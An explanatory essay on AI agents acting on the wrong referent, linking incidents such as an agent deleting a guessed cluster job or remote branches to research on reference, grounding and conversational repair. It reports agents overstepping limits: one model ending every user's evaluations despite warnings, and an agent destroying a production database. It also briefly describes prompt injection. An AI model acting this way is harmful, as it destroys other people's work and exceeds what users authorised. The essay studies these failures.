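# Referent misidentification in AI agents and lessons from conversational repair

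## What it means to act on the wrong referent

The referent of a word or phrase is the particular person, object, file or record that someone means by it. A listener who takes the phrase to mean a different one has misidentified the referent, and may then carry out the right action on the wrong thing. People often make this mistake in conversation and usually correct it within seconds. An AI agent, a language model that uses tools to send email, edit files or change records, can make the same mistake and may finish the action before anyone notices.

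Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example adapted from an internal incident log. A user typed "cancel my job", where a job is a program submitted to run on a cluster, a group of computers that work as one pool. The agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the closest matching name, and tried to delete it. Anthropic objects that the user may have meant a different job and that the one the agent picked may have belonged to somebody else, though the company does not report whose it was.

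Another incident from the log began with a request to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Local branches are stored on a programmer's own machine, and remote branches are stored on a server that colleagues can usually reach. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to match against them, and issued a delete command. The user may have wanted to delete only local branches.

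### From a phrase to an identifier

The language model inside an agent takes in text and produces text. To act on anything, it writes a tool call, an instruction that tells a piece of software what action to take and on what target. The software carries out the instruction and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. Some tool calls change things, while others only read information. A lookup is a read-only call that searches for records matching a description.

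Software that deletes or cancels things generally cannot act on a phrase like "my job". It needs an identifier, a code that belongs to exactly one record. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, in a system that holds two reservations under that name, FR-5113 and FR-5832. To cancel a reservation, the agent has to link the name to one of these codes, a step called binding.

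Until the agent has bound the name, both reservations are in the candidate set, which is the set of records that could still be the referent given what the agent has seen. The user's request is worded as if there were only one. Linguists call such an unstated assumption a presupposition, and Zhao and colleagues use presupposition to explain when an agent may act. "Cancel my job" likewise presupposes that the user has one job, or at least that one is the obvious one to cancel.

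After the agent binds the user's words to a referent, those words no longer affect the action. A reservation system that receives a cancellation for FR-5113 has a valid code and a permitted action, and nothing in the call shows that the user meant FR-5832, so no error message appears. The cluster case has an additional weakness, because ranking by name similarity puts some job at the top of any non-empty list, even if the job the user meant isn't on it.

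### What the words fit and what the speaker means

"My job", "Sophia Silva" and "old branches" are referring expressions, the words people use to pick out a referent. In *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966), the philosopher Keith Donnellan argued that phrases of the form "the so-and-so" have two uses, and that the referent is whatever the words fit in only one of them. In the other, which he calls the referential use, the speaker uses the description to direct the listener's attention to a particular thing, and another description would have done as well. For example, a speaker might say "Bring me the book on the table" with a certain book in mind that is in fact lying beside the table. The listener can fulfil the order by fetching that book and asking whether it is the one the speaker meant, even though no book is on the table.

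Now suppose someone has reportedly put a book on a prize antique table where nothing should ever stand. In this case, the attributive use, the same order concerns whatever book is there. If the table is bare, nobody can obey the order, because only a book that fits the description could be the right one. The sentence is the same in both uses, so a listener cannot tell from the wording alone which use the speaker intends.

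Saul Kripke accepted that speakers do this but disputed what it proves about language. In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, Kripke (1977) distinguishes the semantic referent, which is what the words pick out, from the speaker's referent. The lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan* quote his definition of the speaker's referent, which is roughly the object that the speaker wishes to talk about and believes to satisfy the words. Given this distinction, Kripke saw no need to give "the" two meanings. The two referents can also differ when a speaker refers to someone without using "the", as when a bystander shouts for Smith to get out of the way of a car, but the man in its path is Jones. Understanding agents doesn't require settling this dispute, because on either account a person can mean one thing while using words that fit another, or that fit several.

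A lookup returns records that fit a description, which is all an agent needs when the request is attributive. For "Cancel every job that has run for more than a week", a complete search finds exactly the jobs to cancel. "Cancel my job" is almost certainly referential, since the user has a particular job in mind. The word "my" limits the candidates to jobs the user owns, but the agent relied on similarity between names, which the request didn't mention. Filtering by owner would have kept the agent away from colleagues' work, but it would not have identified the right job for a user with three running. "Old branches" is a mixed case. The user may well have had no list in mind and wanted whichever branches were old, but whether to look among local or remote branches still depended on what the user meant.

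An agent can also misidentify the referent of a proper name, even though the name contains no description that could fail to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "Boris", which might refer to a former British prime minister or a mutual friend. The philosopher David Kaplan held that the name refers to whichever one the speaker intends to talk about. A competing proposal is that a name refers to its most salient bearer in the context, but the encyclopedia notes that phrases like "the other David" are awkward for this view. An agent that takes the top search result is in effect following the salience rule, but a ranking algorithm has determined which bearer is most salient, and the user may never have seen the results.

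### Drawing the boundaries

An agent commits a wrong-referent action when it performs the kind of action the user asked for on a target the user did not mean. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) define an "entity binding failure" in nearly the same way, as selecting the correct tool but an entity other than the intended one. They add that a request can contain several referring expressions. For "Send Alex the latest launch document", the agent must identify both a person and a document, and getting either wrong is enough for failure. On tasks they designed to be ambiguous or confusing, agents without special precautions acted on the wrong entity in about a quarter of runs but never chose the wrong tool.

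The definition describes an outcome and assigns no blame. If a user types the wrong job name, the agent deletes a job the user did not mean to lose, even though it read the request correctly. Kaplan describes a similar case, in which someone has replaced the portrait of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap behind a speaker's desk with one of the politician Spiro Agnew. The speaker points backwards without looking and says that *that* is a picture of a great philosopher. Kaplan concluded that the speaker had said something false about the picture of Agnew. Private intention does not override everything a speaker visibly does, and it would be odd to hold an agent to a stricter standard than a human listener. Conversely, an agent that guesses between two Sophia Silvas will sometimes cancel the right flight. No wrong-referent action has then occurred, but Suresh Babu and Indukuri still count the guess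 as unsafe if nothing in the request or the records could have settled which one the user meant. That seems right, since the lucky result does not make the guess any better founded.

Three other errors look similar to acting on the wrong referent. The easiest to distinguish is choosing the wrong action. An agent that deletes a meeting the user asked it to move has chosen the wrong action, whereas one that moves a different meeting has acted on the wrong referent.

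Exceeding what the user authorised is harder to distinguish from acting on the wrong referent. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the report that accompanied a new model in April 2026, describes a researcher who asked an earlier version of that model to end one specific evaluation running on a server. The model did so in a way that ended all similar evaluations for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful. Nothing in the account suggests any doubt about which evaluation the researcher meant. The fault lay in the method the model used to end it, which also ended everyone else's.

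In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. If the agent then sends a customer list to the attacker's address, it has correctly identified the address the instructions specified, but it was wrong to follow the attacker's instructions.

A real case can fit two of these descriptions. If the job on the cluster belonged to a colleague, the agent had chosen a target the user did not mean and was also about to delete something the user probably had no right to delete. Anthropic classifies the branches incident as "scope escalation", meaning the agent went further than the user had allowed. The incident can also be described as the agent taking "old branches" to include remote branches when the user meant only local ones. Each description is accurate if, and only if, the user meant just the local branches.

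The law of agency governs people who act on behalf of others. Zhao and colleagues cite the American Law Institute's 1958 restatement of that law, under which an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it. By that standard, an AI agent that can see two Sophia Silvas and picks one acts without authority, even if it picks the one the user meant.

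A user can also approve an action whose target is wrong. In early 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the infrastructure of his course platform, DataTalks.Club. Fortune (2026) reported that a small setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to erase the live system when it should only have cleaned up duplicates. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing the real resources under its control. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424*, an outdated state file was restored before the command to destroy everything ran. The command deleted the database and its automated snapshots, putting two and a half years of data at risk until Amazon's cloud division restored a copy. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, based on an interview with Grigorev, lists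 his approval of the destroy command among the causes. The state file, rather than an ambiguous name, linked the command to the production system.

### Non-understanding and misunderstanding

Whether a hearer has any chance of catching an error before acting on it depends on what they believe at that moment. In *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings*, Hirst, McRoy and colleagues (1994), who were building computer models of dialogue at the University of Toronto, distinguish two cases. In non-understanding, the hearer fails to find a complete and unique interpretation of what someone has said, either because they find none or because they find more than one and can't choose, and they are aware of the problem. In misunderstanding, the hearer settles on a wrong interpretation that they believe is complete and correct, so they are unaware of the problem, at least at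 first.

Hirst and colleagues reproduce a recorded conversation that contains both non-understanding and misunderstanding. One person asks about "that weird creature over there". The other doesn't know where to look, which is non-understanding, and asks whether it is the one in the corner. The first person makes a sound of assent, and the second confidently explains that the thing is just a fern. This is a misunderstanding, and it comes to light only because the first person objects that they meant the one to the left of it, which turns out to be the television aerial.

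Hirst and colleagues also distinguish misunderstanding from misconception, which is an error in what a person believed before the conversation began. Either can lead an agent to act on the wrong referent. In the cluster case, the agent may have misunderstood "my job". In Grigorev's case, the request to remove the duplicates was clear enough, and the mistake was about which resources the state file covered. Anthropic's category of "honest mistakes" is closer to misconception. Its examples are an agent that mistakes a shared resource for one used only in testing, or someone else's branch for its own. Asking what the user meant would do little to prevent errors of this kind, but checking the record might help.

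Applying the distinction to software takes care because "aware" is a word about people. For an agent, a workable test is whether anything in its processing leads it to stop, search further or ask. The distinction is still less clear for agents than for human hearers. Zhao and colleagues gave agents a search result that displayed one record and gave a count of two. Most of the 36 older agents could report the count when asked about it separately, and most of those still went ahead in at least a quarter of runs. If a person could state that there were two Sophia Silvas and cancelled one at random, most people would call that careless rather than a misunderstanding. The newest Claude and GPT models in the same study opened the second record every time and then did not act.

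The most obvious remedy is to instruct an agent to ask when in doubt, but this only helps with non-understanding, where the doubt already exists. An agent that has misunderstood has settled on one job and sees no other candidate, so it has no reason to ask. Some sign of trouble has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a second record in the search result or from the user's reaction. In the conversation about the fern, the reaction came one turn later, and the only thing to take back was a remark about a plant. A user who learns from a deletion message which job the agent took "my job" to mean can object just as quickly, but the job has already stopped.

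## How speakers and listeners agree on what is meant

In conversation, people normally settle what they are talking about before they move on. From the 1980s onwards, the psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues at Stanford University studied how people do this. The researchers began by rejecting a model of reference that suits writing better than talk. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) call it the literary model in *Referring as a collaborative process*.

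In the literary model, a speaker refers to something the way an author does for distant readers. The speaker chooses a name, a pronoun or a description such as "the clown with a red nose", and intends it to identify one referent given the common ground, which is what the speaker and listener take each other to know and accept. The speaker has finished referring once the phrase is spoken, and the listener identifies the referent or fails to, without influencing how the speaker refers. A one-line request to an agent comes close to this model, but conversation differs from it because speakers have little time to plan, speech fades at once, and listeners react while the speaker is still talking.

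### Presenting and accepting a noun phrase

In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's model, one person presents a noun phrase and the conversation moves on when both have accepted it. Someone who says "the dog that just barked" assumes that the listener is paying attention, can see the referent as a dog that just barked, and can pick it out using that description and their common ground. The listener can accept the phrase by nodding, saying "yes", or carrying on, which both people treat as acceptance. A listener who can't accept it might ask "The dog that just what?" or "Which one?", or object that the thing is a toy. Carrying on is fairly weak evidence of understanding, since the listener may have misunderstood without noticing or may be pretending to understand.

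When a speaker's description doesn't work, either person can repair it. The speaker may correct a slip, either person may add to the description, or the listener may offer a different one, which replaces the original if the speaker agrees. They judge each new version in the same way until they reach one that both accept.

Speakers often start this process with a phrase they know may not be good enough, which would make no sense in the literary model. With a trial noun phrase, the speaker uses a rising tone to ask whether the listener recognises the referent. In one recorded conversation, a speaker tried "Fords?" and got no answer, tried "Mrs. Holmes Ford?" and then "the cellist?", and went on with the story only when the listener said "Oh yes". In an installment noun phrase, the speaker gives one part ("the one with the triangle to the right"), waits for an "okay", and then gives the next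 ("with the square connected to it"). A dummy noun phrase such as "what's-his-name" stands in until someone finds a better one. A proxy noun phrase is supplied by the listener, as when one person said "And number 12 is, uh" and the other said "Chair".

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain these habits with a principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that people try to keep down the total work done by speaker and listener. A speaker who doesn't know what the listener will recognise can reach agreement faster by trying "Fords?" than by composing a description sure to succeed.

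A plain phrase like "my job" has none of these markings, and the speaker expects the listener to carry on. The listener is also under some pressure to do so, because the speaker evidently thought the phrase was adequate, and questioning it might cause offence or make the listener look incompetent. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs think people therefore tolerate some lack of understanding, and sometimes pretend to understand, hoping the gaps will fill in later or won't matter.

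### The tangram experiment

To observe the process, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs seated the two students in each pair on opposite sides of an opaque screen. Both students had the same 12 cards showing tangram figures, which are abstract shapes from an old Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a fixed order. The other, the matcher, had to arrange their own cards in that order, and the two could talk as much as they needed. Eight pairs did this six times each, with a new order every time.

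Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first trial and 8 in the sixth and last. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director started with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and finished with "the ice skater". Matchers asked for more description on 36% of placements in the first trial and 3% in the last. The share of placements that took only the simplest exchange, in which the director named a figure and the matcher said something like "okay", rose from 18% to 84%. The error rate was 2%.

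Directors used fewer words as they worked through the first trial, about 4.6 fewer with each position. Elimination could explain this, because few figures are left towards the end of a trial and a short description is enough. But elimination alone should have produced the same decline on every trial, and by the sixth it was only 0.4 words per position. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs take this as a sign that the pairs were by then relying on descriptions they had already agreed on. The argument is weaker than it looks, because directors used only eight words per figure on the sixth trial and had little left to cut.

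*Changing Ideas about Reference*, by Clark and Bangerter, describes an experiment that Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer published in 1966. Some participants described figures to a partner who could answer, and others spoke into a tape recorder for future partners. When the partner could answer, the descriptions shrank from ten words to two over repeated references. Clark and Bangerter report that the tape-recorded descriptions did not shrink at all.

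The descriptions that survived in the tangram experiment mostly relied on lasting properties, such as shape. Of all references, 90% relied only on lasting properties and 2% relied only on passing ones, such as "the first one from last time". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs suggest that passing properties are easy to confuse because they change between mentions. "The latest launch document" relies on a passing property, so it may fit a different file by the time an agent runs its search.

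The task was easier than most office work in one respect, because both students knew they had the same 12 figures and the right card was always in front of the matcher. A user and an agent can't be sure that a list of search results includes the item the user means.

### How much understanding is enough

Clark and Schaefer's *Contributing to Discourse* (1989) extended the model from references to everything people say to each other. An utterance is at first only a presentation. It becomes a contribution to the conversation when speaker and listener both believe that the listener has understood it well enough for their current purposes. They call this standard the grounding criterion, and grounding is the joint work of meeting it.

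The listener's part is to give evidence of understanding, and the speaker usually has some expectation of how strong that evidence should be. Clark and Schaefer distinguish five kinds, running roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Continued attention, in which the listener goes on looking and listening with no sign of trouble.
2. A relevant next turn, such as an answer that fits the question.
3. Acknowledgement, such as a nod or "uh huh".
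4. Demonstration, in which the listener shows what they have understood, for example by paraphrasing it.
5. Display, in which the listener repeats the speaker's words exactly.

When a listener gives evidence of having understood, the speaker has to accept that evidence, and the acceptance has to be accepted in turn. This could in principle go on forever, but it stops because people expect each round to need weaker evidence than the one before. In one of Clark and Schaefer's examples, a speaker gives a book number, "F six two". The listener repeats it, the speaker says "yes", and the listener ends the exchange with "thanks very much".

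Exact repetition works well for confirming a book number, where only the words need to be right, but is much less useful for confirming what a referring expression refers to. An agent that replies "I'll cancel your job" repeats the user's words without showing which job it means. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes several ways people establish which thing is meant, including offering a different description of it. When one speaker mentioned "that young gentleman from the park", the other asked, "Joe Wright you mean?" This reply demonstrates how the listener understood the description, so it exposes a wrong guess in a way that repetition can't. An agent could do the same by giving the name and start time of the job it had found.

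Clark and Brennan also stress that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood. If they only waited for signs of trouble, they would often accept things they had little reason to accept. Similarly, the lack of an error message when a cancellation goes through is not positive evidence that an agent cancelled the right thing.

How much evidence of understanding people need depends on their purpose. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs give the example of a man telling someone where he lives. If she needs to find the house, she will make sure she has understood the address, but if they are making small talk at a party, she will let most of it pass without checking. In British calls to directory enquiries, callers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, according to Clark and Brennan. The same reasoning suggests that an agent reporting on the status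 of "my job" can assume the most likely candidate, because if it is wrong, the user just has to ask again. An agent about to delete the job should have stronger evidence of which job the user means.

The criterion has less evidence behind it than the rest of the theory. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs acknowledge that their findings don't bear on it directly, because the tangram task didn't vary what was at stake. Clark and Schaefer likewise treat which presentations need which evidence as an empirical question. The two parties may also apply different standards without realising it. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who is teaching his five-year-old a game and keeps checking long after the child is satisfied. An agent can easily be in the child's position, satisfied before the user would be, and the user may have no way of telling how low a standard it applied.

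People ask for confirmation of only some phrases, and an experiment that Clark and Bangerter recount suggests when. A student approached people on the Stanford campus, handed them a photograph showing four types of flowers, and asked, "How would you describe the colour of this flower?" When one flower stood out slightly, 55% described it straight away and the others asked which one he meant. When none stood out, only 15% picked a flower and the other 85% asked, even though nothing depended on the answer.

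What stands out also depends on more than looks. In a second version, the photograph showed Ronald Reagan, then president, next to his budget director, David Stockman, with neither more prominent. Asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80% of people answered "Reagan" and nobody answered "Stockman". Asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", nobody answered "Reagan", 20% answered "Stockman", and the rest asked for clarification. The first question presupposed that the man was familiar, and the second that he was unfamiliar. People chose whoever stood out given everything they shared with the questioner, including what he seemed to assume. Ranking jobs by the similarity of their names uses very little of this shared information.

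### What typing provides and lacks

The methods people use for grounding depend on the medium. Clark and Brennan (1991) list eight properties that a medium may have. The first three media in the table come from their paper, and the last column applies their definitions to typed instructions for an agent.

| Property | Meaning | Face to face | Linked terminals | Email | Instructions to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
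| Copresence | Both share the same physical surroundings | Yes | No | No | No |
| Visibility | Each can see the other | Yes | No | No | No, though the user may see a log of the agent's steps |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cotemporality | One receives a message roughly as the other produces it | Yes | Yes | No | Only while the user is there |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | No | No | Seldom |
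| Sequentiality | Their turns stay in order | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |
| Reviewability | They can look back at earlier messages | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revisability | The sender can revise a message before sending it | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Typed instructions have two advantages over speech, since the user can improve a vague phrase before sending it and the exact words stay available throughout the task. But they don't allow most of the ways that speakers and listeners settle a reference as they talk. A trial noun phrase depends on a rising tone, and a question mark is a poor substitute. Fox Tree and Clark (2013) point out that spoken feedback can carry information beyond the words themselves. The user also can't point at a job or watch the agent's face for signs of puzzlement.

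Typing also seems to discourage people from settling a reference as a separate step. In a study by Philip Cohen that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs discuss, one person told another how to assemble a water pump, either by telephone or by typing. Instructors on the telephone were more likely to explicitly ask their partner to identify a part before going on. Someone who writes "Cancel my job" skips that step by naming the target and ordering the action in the same message.

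Clark and Brennan then list eleven costs that vary with the medium. The speaker has to formulate and produce an utterance, and the listener has to receive and understand it. Both bear the costs of starting a conversation, delays, badly timed responses, changes of speaker, showing each other things, mistakes and repairs. Typing is slower than talking, so people use fewer words, which may be one reason requests to agents are so short. Changing speakers is quick face to face but slow when the other person has gone to lunch and won't answer the agent's question for an hour.

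Clark and Brennan's list of costs also includes mistakes and repairs, and they note that a mistake counts for more when its consequences are more serious. Guessing saves the effort of asking and answering a question, but if nobody can restore the deleted job, a question that takes an hour to answer may still be less trouble overall. An extra lookup is better still, since it takes no effort from the user. Least collaborative effort therefore doesn't justify guessing before a destructive action, as long as the consequences of a wrong guess are counted.

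An experiment with Lego shows how much people gain from seeing what their partner is about to do. In Clark and Krych (2004), *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, a director told a builder how to assemble ten models. Some directors could see the builder's workspace, some could not, and others recorded their instructions on tape. Clark and Bangerter report that pairs took less than half the time when the director could see the workspace. Builders would hold up a block, or poise it just above where they thought it should go, and the director would say "yeah" or change the instruction mid-sentence. Builders who worked from tapes made more than ten times as many errors as those with a live director.

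Someone who types a request and leaves the agent to carry it out is in much the same position as the directors who recorded their instructions on tape. The agent can in principle do what the builders did and show the record it has chosen before acting on it. Otherwise, the first evidence of what it understood is its next action, which may be deleting the record. This kind of evidence, the relevant next turn, is the second-weakest on Clark and Schaefer's list.

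### Whose perspective comes first

Clark and others had suggested that listeners look for a referent only among things in the common ground. Keysar, Barr and colleagues argued instead, in *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (2000), that listeners sometimes start from their own perspective, considering anything that fits the words, and use common ground afterwards to correct their mistakes.

In the first experiment, 20 participants each sat across from a director with an upright grid of 16 slots between them. Some slots were closed on the director's side, so only the participant could see what was inside. In one arrangement, the participant saw three candles and the director saw only the two larger ones. The director, a research assistant following a script, told the participant to move "the small candle". He could only have meant the smaller of the two he could see, but the phrase better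 fitted the hidden candle, which was the smallest of the three the participant saw.

Participants reached for the hidden object in 23% of these trials and moved it in 17%. When the hidden slot held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey instead of a candle, nobody reached for it. Eye tracking showed that people also took about 1.4 seconds longer on average to settle on the right object when a competing object was hidden. In a second experiment, with 40 participants, Keysar and colleagues had people place the hidden objects in the slots themselves, so that everyone knew what the director couldn't see. Participants still reached for the hidden object in 20% of trials and moved it in 15%.

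Before the critical instruction in Keysar and colleagues' second experiment, participants had looked mainly at the shared objects. The results are compatible with common ground making listeners less likely to consider a hidden object without preventing them from doing so, and Keysar and colleagues did not conclude that people ignore common ground. They suggested that listeners start from their own view because it takes little effort, and that listeners can be lax because their partners will catch the errors.

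Researchers who see conversation as shared work reply that the director's script was unnaturally vague. A speaker who knows that the listener can see extra objects will normally add detail, and the listener will rely on it. Hawkins and Goodman (2016) tested this in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* with an online version of the task that used typed messages. Matchers tried to move the hidden object in 43% of critical cases when directors had to send the scripted instructions, but in 24% when a different set of directors wrote their own. Independent judges rated the directors' own descriptions as fitting the intended object much better than the hidden one, whereas the scripted wording had fitted the hidden object at least as well.

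*The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018) found that speakers gave more informative descriptions when parts of the display were hidden from them. Listeners paired with a speaker who followed a script made fewer errors over the session, apparently because they learned not to expect much help. Hawkins and colleagues see this as a division of labour, in which the effort each person puts into considering the other's perspective depends on how much effort they expect from the other. This idea is similar to least collaborative effort.

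The reply explains much of the original result but not all of it. An error rate of 24% is still high, although it drops to 10% without the two hardest sets of objects. *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?* reports that adults made more errors when they had to follow instructions from the speaker's perspective than when they followed an arbitrary rule, so taking another person's perspective does seem to be hard in itself. However, Rubio-Fernández (2017) disputes that the task reliably tests this ability. *Listeners' eyes show spontaneous sensitivity to perspective* sums up much of the later research as favouring a mixed process, in which listeners weigh the speaker's perspective along with other cues from the start. This seems the most likely answer, and it allows for listeners occasionally choosing an object the speaker cannot see.

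An agent that has just run a lookup is in a similar position to the participant, because it can see records that the user may never have seen. If it ranks them by how well they fit the user's words, it will choose an unseen record whenever that record fits best, like a participant choosing the hidden candle. The agent also has less information than the participants, who knew which slots the director couldn't see into, because it often can't tell which records the user has looked at. Hawkins and colleagues found that speakers help the listener, but this help depends on the speaker knowing that something is hidden. A user who doesn't know that the system holds a second reservation for Sophia Silva has no reason to type the code.

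## How conversation catches and corrects misunderstanding

Two people can both think they have agreed on what they are referring to and still have different things in mind. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk line by line, use the word "repair" for whatever people do about trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks gave the field's basic account of repair in 1977 in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, drawing on a large collection of taped conversations. They preferred "repair" to "correction" because often nobody has made a mistake. For example, a speaker who breaks off to search for the name Karen has said nothing wrong. Many clear errors also pass without anyone stopping to correct them.

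### Who starts a repair and who finishes it

Every repair has a trouble source, the stretch of talk that needs attention. Someone initiates the repair by signalling a problem, and if all goes well someone supplies a solution. Schegloff and colleagues separate these steps because different people can take them. A speaker who said "this year, I mean this quarter" took both steps alone. When another speaker couldn't think of the first name of a writer called Watts, the listener supplied "Dan Watts". When a listener starts the repair, the speaker usually finishes it. For example, one speaker said that Al was there that day, was asked "He is?" and replied, "Well, he was."

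People can start a repair in the same turn as the trouble, in the brief gap after it, in the listener's next turn, or in the speaker's following turn. They repair references to other people at all four points. One speaker switched from "Bill" to "Bud" in mid-sentence, and another mentioned "the Snows" and then added "Mrs. Randolph Snow?" A listener who heard that Michael had come by asked "Who's Michael?" In a conversation about a card game, a speaker complained about Ellen's bidding while the listener said "yeah" and "uh huh". These replies didn't show which woman the listener had in mind, and the speaker later noticed the slip without help and added "I mean Elva".

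Speakers correct themselves far more often than listeners correct them. Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, using "preference" to describe a pattern in how people take turns, regardless of what anyone wants. Speakers get the first chance to correct themselves because listeners hold back. When a boy playing tag counted "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten", a girl waited until he had finished before she asked "Eleven?" Even listeners who know the right word tend to point out the wrong one and let the speaker fix it. When a man said he liked the "waiter", his listener asked "Waiter?" and he replied "Waitress, sorry." Listeners who do offer a correction usually soften it with "you mean" or "I think".

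Giving the speaker the first chance to repair a reference works well because the speaker knows which thing they meant, while the listener can only infer it. But someone who types "cancel my job" may not use that chance, because the phrase looks fine to them. Schegloff and colleagues also point out that a listener who understands enough to correct a speaker usually understands enough to carry on, and mostly does so without correcting them.

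### Choosing a question

In a short exchange in their collection, a listener switches from one way of asking to another. The listener had asked a visitor how long they would be staying, and the visitor answered "not too long", just until Monday. The listener began to repeat the answer, got as far as "til", broke off and said, "oh you mean like a week from tomorrow". The visitor said yes. If a week from tomorrow was a Monday, tomorrow was too, so they were talking on a Sunday and "Monday" could mean either day. If the listener had asked "Till Monday?", the visitor could have truthfully said yes with either day in mind. The listener instead named one of the two days, so the visitor's yes confirmed which Monday they meant.

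In a longer exchange, a listener began with weaker questions, and the first two did not expose a misunderstanding. A speaker mentioned a cousin who "teaches there". The listener asked where, and the speaker said Columbia. The listener, thinking of Columbia University in New York, asked "Columbia?" and the speaker said "uh huh". The listener then asked "You mean Manhattan?", and the speaker said no and explained that it was a big university in a place called Columbia.

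In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) examined whether people ask for clarification in the same ways outside English. They filmed relaxed talk among relatives and friends in 12 languages from eight families, including Mandarin, Argentine Sign Language and Siwu, a language of Ghana. In 48.5 hours they found 2,053 repairs that a listener started, or one every 1.4 minutes. This rate includes trouble with hearing and leaves out misunderstandings the listener didn't notice, so it doesn't measure how often people misunderstand each other.

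Three kinds of question made up about 92% of the cases. The examples in this table are invented, but the lengths are averages from Dingemanse and colleagues' recordings.

| Type | Example after "Cancel my job" | What it tells the speaker | What the speaker usually does | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Sorry?" | Something went wrong | Repeats the whole turn | 3.7 |
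| Restricted request | "Which job?" | Which part went wrong | Repeats or clarifies that part | 10.4 |
| Restricted offer | "You mean the one from this morning?" | What the listener thinks it means | Confirms or corrects it | 13.0 |

An open request takes the listener almost no effort and leaves the work to the speaker, while a restricted offer takes more effort from the listener and often lets the speaker just say "yeah". Dingemanse and colleagues found that people tend to ask the most specific question they can, even though a listener who cared only about their own effort would always say "huh?". They estimate that listeners chose an open request 39% of the time when nothing had interfered, and 76% to 78% of the time when there was noise, when people were talking over each other, or when the listener was busy with something else. If a first question failed, the next was an open request less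 than 20% of the time. Question and answer together were on average about as long as the turn that caused the trouble. Length is a fair measure of effort in casual talk, but it doesn't include the consequences of acting on a misunderstanding that nobody repairs.

People accept longer exchanges when a misunderstanding would matter. Albert and de Ruiter (2018), in *Repair*, describe a girl telling her mother and a family friend about an arrangement to meet someone. The mother asked whether she meant seven in the morning, and the girl said evening. The mother's guess was wrong but still useful, because it was specific enough for the girl to reject. The friend then asked "Next Thursday", and the girl confirmed it. Albert and de Ruiter consider such checks cumbersome but the most secure method available, which is why people use them for times and places.

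A restricted offer helps only if it identifies a single referent. The question "In the corner?" didn't settle which "weird creature" the speaker meant, because there was also a fern in the corner. An agent that asks "Do you mean the job on the cluster?" makes the same mistake if the user has three jobs there.

Rank can affect who does the work of repairing a misunderstanding. Sidnell and Vũ (2024), in *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity*, collected 96 repairs from casual conversations in cafés and restaurants in Hanoi. Senior speakers often said "huh?" and left the other person to sort out the problem, while juniors tended to repeat what a senior had said and ask for confirmation. Sidnell and Vũ saw no clear difference by rank in offers of a reworded interpretation. Vietnamese was not among the 12 languages in the larger study, so these findings qualify that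 study without contradicting its data. A deferential listener may therefore put in more effort without being any more likely to expose a wrong referent, since a listener can repeat a word correctly and still misunderstand what it refers to.

Listeners ask these questions only when they sense trouble. The visitor's listener asked because two Mondays had come to mind. A listener who had thought only of tomorrow would have said something like "Oh, that's soon" and carried on. In the terms of Hirst and colleagues, the questions deal with non-understanding, so misunderstanding has to come to light in some other way.

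### When the reply gives the misunderstanding away

A reply usually shows how the listener understood the previous remark, whether or not the listener intends it to. Someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine" shows that they heard a question, think the speaker has finished, and took the question as routine. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, describes how speakers use this evidence. The speaker says something, the listener's response shows a misunderstanding, and the speaker corrects it. He calls the correction third-position repair because it comes after the speaker's original turn and the listener's response.

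His clearest example of a wrong referent comes from a civil defence headquarters, where a press officer was collecting information for the media. She asked the chief engineer "which ones are closed, and which ones are open". He answered "Most of them" and began pointing, saying "This, this, this". She told him that she meant the roads, not the shelters. He said "Oh!", paused for eight seconds, checked that she wanted the closed ones, and started again with "Broadway". Her question had been clear to her, and he had felt no need to query it, but the places he pointed at showed her that he had misunderstood.

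Schegloff finds that these repairs follow a regular pattern. They commonly open with "no" or "oh". The speaker may then reject the wrong understanding ("I don't mean on the shelters") and usually goes on to give the right one ("I mean on the roads"). Speakers can leave parts out. In a group therapy session, for example, the therapist remarked that something was "a little different from last week", and a teenager answered that the whole group had been in hysterics last week. The therapist said, "No, I mean Al." Naming the wrong referent as well as the right one shows the listener where they went wrong. To do this, the speaker has to work out what the listener was thinking, and Schegloff notes that speakers sometimes can't.

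For any of this to work, the speaker must be able to observe the reply, and the reply must differ depending on which referent the listener chose. Pointing at shelters meets both conditions. The "uh huh" in the conversation about Ellen and Elva doesn't meet the second, and neither does an agent's report that only repeats the user's words.

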